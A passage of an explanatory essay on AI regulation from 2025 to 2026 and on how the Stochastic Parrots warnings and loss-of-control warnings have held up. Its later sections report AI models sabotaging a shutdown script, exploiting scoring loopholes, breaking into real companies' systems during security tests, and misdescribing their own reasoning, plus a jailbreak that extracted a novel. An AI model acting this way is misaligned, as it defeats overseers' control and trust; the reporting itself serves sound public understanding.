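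| The government's own use of AI | The budget office sets minimum safeguards for agencies | The new administration rewrote them in April 2025 |

The order did little about the energy use that the authors of the Stochastic Parrots paper had put at the top of their list.

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. For catastrophic risk, this removed the only federal requirement that companies tell the government what they were training. For discrimination, the main loss was in the budget office's rules, which had required agencies to check systems that affect people's rights for discrimination, and to reduce any they found or stop using the system. The replacement rules still require testing, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" systems, but they no longer specifically require agencies to look for discrimination.

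Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order calling for AI free from "engineered social agendas". That month, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law removed its AI guidance from its website. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing rules on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order covered banks, landlords and employers of every sort, and did not concern superintelligence. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it. Most of the cases that Latanya Sweeney, Buolamwini and others had measured were of this kind, because there is seldom proof that software was meant to discriminate.

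### The safety institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. The institute's early plans covered "societal impacts" as well as weapons and loss of control. In February 2024 it drew attention to racial bias in the output of image generators. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse.

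This is the clearest example of a public body dropping bias in favour of graver dangers. Ministers explicitly chose to do so and said the other risks were more serious. But they also dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name, three days after the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain was courting AI investment and wanted good relations with Washington. The institute's work still covered some present harms, including fraud and child abuse images.

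The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had measured racial differences in face matching in 2019. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the agency had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to outside research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on security risks and foreign AI systems. In a plan that July, the White House asked the standards agency to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks.

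American policymakers therefore dropped both "fairness" and "safety" from their vocabulary at the same time. They kept "national security", which covers part of the catastrophic-risk agenda and almost none of the AI ethics agenda.

The research left governments free to define safety more broadly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found many on practical faults in current systems. The largest group was about systems that fail on noisy or unusual data. They warn that presenting the field as a defence against extinction may turn people who doubt that danger against safety measures in general. They left out most preprints and all forum posts, so their sample makes the field look more focused on practical problems than it is.

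### Laws against discrimination

New York City passed the first notable law, on hiring software, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that the software will be used. The auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the software, although anyone who sued could use the ratio as evidence.

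Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer can decide for itself that its software does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the state's auditors reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

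Colorado tried a much broader approach in May 2024, when Governor Jared Polis signed the country's first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about areas such as jobs, housing, health care, lending and education. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies that made or used such systems had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. They also had to assess the systems' effects, notify consumers, and let people correct data and appeal.

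Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Governor Polis had signed it with "reservations", and in August 2025 he approved a delay from February to June 2026, citing high costs for businesses and for state and local government (Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* attributes the original law's troubles to criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court.

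ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of automated decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation. EPIC, a privacy group that regretted the change, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the requirement for a risk management programme is also gone. A person turned down by a system may therefore learn that software was involved, but this law no longer specifically requires the company to make sure beforehand that the software does not discriminate.

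Colorado may be unable to enforce even the replacement law in January. Musk's company xAI sued the state over the original law, and LawFuel reports that a court order suspending enforcement also covers the replacement, until two weeks after a judge rules on a request that xAI has not yet filed.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed protections. The European Commission proposed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in April 2021, and the Act became law in August 2024. Companies that supply software for hiring, credit, policing or public benefits must examine their training data for bias, document the software and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not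 ready and partly to ease the burden on business. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the duties until December 2027.

Some protections took effect on schedule. California applied its employment discrimination rules to automated systems in October 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates, even unintentionally. Both states adopted these rules after the extinction warnings of 2023, so the warnings did not stop them from acting on discrimination.

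### Laws against catastrophe

Those who feared extinction from AI lost their first big fight in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other extreme damage, and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

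A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

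California's SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which partly answers the ethics researchers' complaint that companies punish people for warnings. It would not protect someone in Timnit Gebru's position who warned about biased training data, because bias does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law.

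The EU added a chapter on general-purpose models to its AI Act during negotiations in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test them, secure them against theft, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| Law | Main harm | Status in December 2026 |
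|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring audits | Discrimination | In force since 2023, with weak enforcement |
| Colorado, automated decisions | Discrimination | Narrower version due in January 2027, enforcement suspended |
| EU, high-risk systems | Discrimination and safety | Most duties deferred to December 2027 |
| EU, largest models | Systemic risks | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophe | In force since January 2026 |
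| New York State, RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Due in January 2027 |

By the end of 2026 the laws on catastrophic AI risk have fared better than the broad laws on discrimination, but they also require less. California's SB 53 covers a handful of rich companies, most of which had already published safety policies, while Colorado's original law would have applied to thousands of employers, banks and landlords. In both states the legislature passed a duty of reasonable care, business fought it, and the state ended up with a duty to disclose instead.

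### Federal bills of 2026

Dozens of AI bills are before the two chambers of Congress, and the ones with serious backing concern the most advanced models (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. Under it, the government would have the leading laboratories audited twice a year, and states could not enforce their laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Trade unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. An AI safety group also criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained*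 (Restrepo, 2026) describes a separate House bill from July that also deals with oversight of frontier models.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms Reuters had learned. Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. The draft would also override state AI laws, but it was unclear which ones because the senators had not published the text.

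The duty of care has therefore returned, but only for catastrophe. Stan's account does not include discrimination among the harms. However, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He thus took other AI legislation off the calendar in favor of a present harm.

### Displacement, lobbying or a change of government

Protections against discrimination expanded in 2023 and 2024, when extinction warnings were new and ministers were quoting them. Biden's order had a civil rights section, Colorado and Illinois passed their laws, and the EU adopted its high-risk rules. The losses came in 2025 and 2026. If the warnings had displaced these protections, the damage ought to have shown first in the earlier years. Legislation is slow, so a delayed effect is possible, but the people who weakened the protections gave their reasons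 at the time.

Polis cited costs and companies cited innovation, while Trump's reason was ideological. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a law that might force AI to give false answers. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, points out that Colorado's own legislature repealed the law and that neither Congress nor a court had overridden it, so federal pressure was not the legal cause. Still, lobbying and a hostile federal government explain the repeal much better than fear of extinction, which nobody gave as a reason.

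The same pressures also set back AI safety campaigners. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order ended the reporting of large training runs, and business opposition helped to defeat California's SB 1047. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Campaigners from both AI ethics and AI safety had opposed the ban, which threatened state laws that each group supported.

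Displacement did happen in some places where officials had to write a short list, including Britain's institute and the EU's code of practice for the largest models. The code's first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version, in July 2025, singles out four risks for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights moved to a broader list of things to consider. The legal argument for this is that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, while a crude program can discriminate just as much as a sophisticated one. That argument is less convincing because the EU then postponed the rules meant to cover crude programs.

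Musk's record suggests how the two causes can combine. He signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, and his company sued to stop Colorado's law on discrimination. A business leader can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still fight rules on the products he sells today. The federal drafts would turn that preference into a bargain, with companies accepting duties about catastrophe in exchange for relief from state laws. The safety group that criticised the June draft had not asked for such a bargain. But if Congress overrides state laws on discrimination in return for rules on catastrophic risk, the people those laws were meant to protect will lose that protection.

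## June 2026: have the 2021 warnings come true?

An article titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on 4 June 2026, according to a Latent Space piece of the same name (2026). (LLM stands for large language model.) Darren O'Connor had published the article on Tumblr, though one reader thought the text might have come from a 26 May post on X by an account that X had since suspended. A user called thdr posted the link to Hacker News, where it drew 79 comments within three hours, many of them hostile.

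O'Connor listed five warnings: that models would become fluent without understanding anything, amplify the bias in their training text, seriously harm the environment, learn from datasets too large to audit, and concentrate "linguistic and cultural power" in the few companies that could afford to train them. He wrote that Google cared most about the last one.

The first four warnings on O'Connor's list appear in the Stochastic Parrots paper, but the fifth was not among its main warnings. Bender and colleagues did make the related complaints that high costs shut out poorer researchers and that models favour dominant viewpoints. Nobody outside Google knows which warnings its managers minded most. O'Connor's list also omits two of the paper's warnings, one about deliberate deception and one about research going in the wrong direction. The warning about research direction is the hardest to defend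 in 2026.

A commenter called tptacek warned other readers on thdr's thread that they were responding to a summary and not to the paper. His example was the risk that synthetic text would get into the training data of later models and make them worse. Bender and colleagues had raised this as a possibility, but he thought O'Connor treated it as something that had happened. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models deteriorate if each generation is trained only on the output of the last. Other researchers found that the damage largely disappears if developers keep the original human text in the training data.

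Several of O'Connor's examples cannot count as fulfilled predictions. He cited Amazon's hiring tool, a hospital program that underestimated the needs of Black patients, and the credit limits of the Apple Card. All three stories broke in 2018 and 2019, before the paper was written, and none involved a large language model. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. O'Connor also wrote that training one large model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. That comparison comes from Emma Strubell's largest estimate, which Google's researchers later found to be far too high.

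### The warnings one by one

A poor summary does not make the paper wrong. The table sets its warnings about harm against newer evidence.

| Warning | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Where mitigation has worked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5 percent of the world's electricity | Google cut the energy for a typical prompt 33-fold in a year | Correct about energy; the authors did not discuss water |
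| Bias | Names alone shifted job candidates' chances by 1 to 3 percentage points | Chatbots seldom express open prejudice | Correct that models reproduce bias; unproven that they generally amplify it |
| Undocumented training data | Developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 | A few open projects publish their data | Correct about most leading companies |
| Abusive material in datasets | More than a million reports in 2025 of suspected child abuse material linked to AI, most of them from one company's training data | Companies can scan data before training | Correct, but the worst cases involve images |
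| Synthetic text and deception | Ten chatbots repeated false news claims 35 percent of the time | Companies close accounts; watermarks help a little | Correct that people would do it; the total damage is unclear |
| Seeing a mind in chatbots | About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment | Newer versions encourage it less | Correct, and already true in 1966 |

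The electricity figure, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2025, covers all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of it. But the agency expected the total to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. For a single model, Mistral Large 2, the French company Mistral estimated that training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 70 times the disputed 284 tonnes in the 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper.

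Estimates of AI's water use vary widely. In 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres, while Mistral estimated that a reply of about a page used 45 millilitres, more than 170 times as much. Much of the gap comes from what each company counted. Google counted the water its data centres use for cooling, while Mistral also included the water needed to generate electricity and make the hardware.

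In their dispute over efficiency, Google was right about the energy needed for a single task, and "Stochastic Parrots" was right about the total. Google cut the energy per task 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but its data centres used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023 because people and companies used them much more.

Bender and colleagues also warned that the harms would fall on the people who benefit least. That closely fits what happened in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had polluted air. Campaigners counted as many as 35 turbines in spring 2025, and the county issued a permit for 15 that July.

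#### Bias after training

The best recent test of hiring bias uses much the same method as Latanya Sweeney's test of advertisements. In a study published in March 2025, Jiafu An and three colleagues randomly assigned names typical of Black or white men or women to about 361,000 invented CVs, then asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to score them. Among candidates with the same qualifications, women scored higher than men, and Black men scored lowest.

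"Stochastic Parrots" predicted that models "will reproduce and even amplify" the biases in their input. The result for Black men fits that prediction, but the result for women is harder to reconcile with it, because text from the internet is not known for favouring women at work. After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further, partly by rewarding replies that human raters approve of, and this can reverse a bias as well as reduce it. Google overcorrected in February 2024, when its image generator produced Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War, and the company had to stop the program from making pictures of people.

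Training of this kind removes open prejudice more easily than hidden associations. Xuechunzi Bai and three colleagues showed this in 2025 with eight models that gave unobjectionable answers to direct questions about race, gender, religion and health. They adapted a psychology test to have the models pair names with words, then asked them to make small decisions. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisor jobs.

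A single striking reply proves little either way, as another exchange on thdr's thread shows. An engineer called ipython described telling Claude, in a demonstration, to give medical records only to doctors. He then claimed to be "Doctor Alice", and by his account Claude refused because Alice was a woman. tptacek asked whether he had introduced a male doctor beforehand, in which case Claude might have been relying on the characters it had been given. To find out, ipython would have had to repeat the test with the genders swapped, and he did not report doing so.

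#### What goes into the training data

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers every year on how much they disclose. The average score fell by 18 points between 2024 and December 2025, partly because the researchers had changed their questions. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. In a June 2026 interview, Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that it still neglected documentation (Satyanarayana, 2026, *Timnit Gebru*).

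Secrecy about training data has caused problems. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Sometimes outsiders can find out what a model was trained on only by extracting the text from it. In January 2026 researchers reported that they had disabled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word.

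But developers of large models can still be open about their training data. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), some 50 times as many as GPT-3, and published what other people need to rebuild its training data. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so the authors' worry about unread text remains. Their proposal for documentation has at least become law in some places. The EU has required a public summary of training data since August 2025, and California since January 2026.

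The abusive material that O'Connor mentioned was in LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford found more than 3,200 entries that he suspected of showing child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version in 2024. Bender and colleagues had written mainly about text. The more specific warning came from Abeba Birhane and two colleagues, who found pornography and racist content in an earlier LAION collection in October 2021.

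Such material keeps turning up. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding more than 120 images of known victims among over 700,000 pictures that researchers had used to train nudity detectors. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon accounted for most of the roughly one million reports in the table. Amazon said it had removed the material before training and had set its scanner to flag anything doubtful, so many of the reports may be false alarms. Amazon's scanning shows that a company can check a huge collection for known illegal images, which is much easier than checking it for subtle prejudice.

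#### Deception and imagined minds

In December 2020, MIT Technology Review already said that people could use the models to produce misinformation, and people have since done so. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models for purposes including propaganda and fraud. The 35 percent in the table comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, which tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news in August 2025. The figure had been 18 percent a year earlier. By the later test, the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer questions about current events and had begun searching the web, where some of what they found was propaganda.

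Bender and colleagues imagined extremists filling a forum with invented supporters, and something close to this has happened. In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models, some in the persona of a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had apparently not noticed. Automatically written term papers, another of the paper's examples, are now common too. In a British survey from early 2025, 88 percent of students had used AI for assessed work, though only 18 percent had put its text directly into what they handed in.

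The damage to elections has been smaller than many people feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. This figure covers only what the fact-checkers caught, not private messages. The 2021 question about watermarks has a partial answer. Google built a watermark for text and tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini replies without users noticing any loss of quality, but anyone can weaken it by rewording the text, and it marks only the output of models whose owners use it.

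Gebru and her colleagues had said well before O'Connor that readers were mistaking fluent text for a mind. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In *We Warned Google people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening*, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) blamed corporate hype and urged journalists to hold the companies to account. The opinion piece *when you talk about these systems as conscious* makes the same point about the biologist Richard Dawkins and credits Gebru with anticipating in 2020 that people like him would see a mind in a chatbot.

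The belief extends beyond a few famous men. In a 2023 survey, published in 2025, one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent measures attachment rather than belief in sentience, but it amounted to about 1.2 million people a week in October 2025. The company said that an update had cut unsuitable replies in conversations showing such attachment by about 80 percent. The warning was good but not new, since Joseph Weizenbaum had seen people confide in ELIZA decades earlier.

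### Larger models and the "garden path"

The doubt about scale is a separate matter because it concerned research, not harm. Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers can learn how to build a machine that understands by building a model that can "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. They advised the field to step back from ever larger models.

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A much bigger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million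 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

This result counts against low expectations of language models for two reasons. First, Bender and colleagues argued that synthetic text seems coherent largely because readers supply the meaning. Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules, so a reader's interpretation can't make an invalid step pass. Second, they described a language model as stitching together sequences from its training data, but no training data contained a proof that nobody had found. If "stitching" also covers combining small steps that each resemble something in the data, then it can produce one of the most sought-after proofs in mathematics, and the word no longer suggests any limit on what a model can do.

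The authors can fairly say that they asked a question and made no forecast about mathematics. The proof also doesn't show that size alone was enough. Claude's developers also trained it by rewarding correct answers, as other laboratories do with their models, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. But these methods were built on large language models, which would have been much weaker if the field had followed the 2021 advice, so the time spent on those models no longer looks wasted.

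Bender had been more definite in 2020, in the paper with Alexander Koller that introduced the octopus thought experiment. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and it failed to continue them correctly. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. Weeks before they presented the paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Their claim is the clearest wrong prediction in the record, because they named a specific task that such a system would be unable to do.

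### Why Bender still denies that models understand

Bender still holds the view behind the octopus story, that a system trained only on the form of language (the words on the page) cannot learn what the words mean. Her position does not depend on models failing at anything, because she thinks their output is only form, however good it becomes, and that people supply any meaning they find in it.

In her January 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender applied this to "reasoning". Companies test their models on fixed sets of questions and infer a general ability from the scores. She objects that nobody has a theory of how the systems get the answers, and suggests instead that they model which words tend to follow which, and that the testers read the result as reasoning. She wrote this ten months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof would not force her to change her mind, because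 a formal proof manipulates symbols by rules and is therefore a success of form.

Two commenters on thdr's thread had the same dispute. Legend2440 thought that systems that prove theorems are obviously more than parrots. plastic-enjoyer replied that their success instead shows that proving theorems takes no understanding, and that people had overrated theorem proving. Legend2440 called this circular, because by that reasoning anything a model achieves never needed understanding.

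The objection is fair if "understanding" is meant to explain what machines can and cannot do. If no achievement could count as evidence of understanding, a lack of understanding cannot help anyone predict what a model will fail at. In 2020 Bender and Koller did use it to predict failure, and they were wrong. The word may still matter for other questions, such as whether a chatbot can mean what it promises or deserves a patient's trust. Weizenbaum's moral objection to machine therapists was of this kind.

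Researchers can also look inside the models instead of arguing from their output. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. "Stitching together" words does not describe this method of calculating well. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was fluent and plausible but false, which is close to what Bender warned about.

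A system can be both capable and unreliable. By the end of 2025, the lawyer Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as nonexistent judgments. Democracy Now! reported that Gebru was still calling the systems "faulty, unreliable" in October 2026, and her criticism is fair of uses like these. The courts had no tool like Lean to reject false citations before a lawyer filed them.

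### The same test for warnings about loss of control

Turing's 1951 remark and I. J. Good's 1965 argument both depended on machines that outperform people at practically everything. AI now outperforms people at some very hard tasks and does a growing share of AI research, which makes Good's idea of machines designing better machines much less fanciful. No machine has taken control, but neither man gave a date, so their warnings have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

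Dario Amodei and his colleagues were more specific in their June 2016 research agenda, which left fairness to others. They described systems that do damage as a side effect of pursuing a goal, that exploit loopholes in how people score them, and that behave badly in situations unlike those they trained in. In June 2025, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's model o3 tried to exploit scoring loopholes in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research tasks.

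The incidents of 2026 were more serious because they reached real companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

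This fits the 2016 agenda well, but it fits Bostrom's best-known scenario less well. In *Superintelligence* he described a machine that behaves well while it is weak, hides its real aims and turns on people once it is strong enough. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, and the models were doing more or less what their testers had asked, but in the wrong place. The incidents therefore support the warning that capable systems can do harm their makers did not intend, but are not evidence of a hidden plan.

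Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a different prediction in 2008. He argued that, unless its designers prevented it, almost any goal-seeking system would resist being turned off because it could not reach its goal once it was off. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the machine down before it finished them. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

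The behaviour Omohundro had predicted did occur, but its cause is in doubt. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment with their own company's model. They suspected that it had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it plainly that the shutdown came first, it complied, and so did o3. In this experiment, confusion about the instructions explains the behaviour at least as well as a drive to survive.

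### Errors in judging a track record

O'Connor counted the warnings that came true and left out the doubt about scale. People who fear losing control of AI can make their own side look better in the same way. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute expected AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Anyone who credits him with warning early should also count that forecast, just as the mistaken "Three plus five equals" prediction should count alongside Bender's foresight about how chatbots would captivate people. Both predictions were wrong about what machines would be able to do and when, but someone can make that mistake and still give a sound warning about harm.

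Vague wording makes it easy to claim afterwards that a prediction was right. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, discovered how vague such wording could be in 1951, after his office reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 20 percent scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A writer who says only that something "could" happen can claim the better score if it does, and deny having predicted anything if it does not.

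Some warnings also deserve little credit as predictions, because they described harms that were already happening and would probably continue. "Stochastic Parrots," for example, warned about some problems that other researchers had already documented. Pointing out such harms can be valuable, and few people outside the field had heard of these in 2021, but it takes less foresight than predicting new ones.

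A correct warning does not prove the theory behind it. An event favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose a sceptic, who thinks that models understand nothing, gives a 95 percent chance that many users will see a mind in them. An enthusiast, who thinks that models understand a great deal, would give about the same figure, since people saw a mind even in ELIZA. Seeing it happen would therefore barely help to decide between their views on understanding. By contrast, if the sceptic had given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2026 and the enthusiast 5 percent, the proof would favour the enthusiast's view of capability by five to one, even though both had thought it unlikely.

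## September to December 2026: the dispute returns with the extinction debate

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing to build a self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

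Earlier resignations had spread much less widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in two days. These figures are for views, not people, though Lichtenberg at one point treats them as accounts. Politicians also reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence.

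### Why Coxon reached so many people

Geoffrey Hinton's fame largely explains why the press listened to him in 2023, but it cannot explain the attention to Coxon, whom few people had heard of. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames reporters' habit of assuming that the people who make a technology must know best. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". But Leike and Sharma had also worked inside the leading companies, and Leike was far more senior than Coxon.

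Lichtenberg's better explanation is that the audience had changed. People who already distrusted the industry were more willing to believe one of its employees. Polls show American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates.

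If that is right, anger about a present harm helped the extinction warning spread, which is roughly the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The Stochastic Parrots paper had listed that harm first, but it discussed carbon emissions and who suffers from them, while most people in the poll were worried about their bills.

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described the process, did not assume that such claims are false. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 110 million views are not evidence for or against the danger.

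### Gebru's answer

Timnit Gebru was already giving interviews about her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, when Coxon resigned. Its subtitle, *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, describes her path out of the industry. In August she had discussed her usual subjects. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) quotes her as saying that the internet, from which companies take their training data, "represents hegemonic views", meaning those of dominant groups. She called Wikipedia overwhelmingly Western and male.

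After Coxon's post, interviewers asked about extinction. Gebru spoke to WIRED on 11 September, to Democracy Now! again on 1 October, and to the journalist Gil Duran for a podcast in November. She accused the companies of using talk of extinction to market their products, hide their responsibility for what those products do, and capture regulators.

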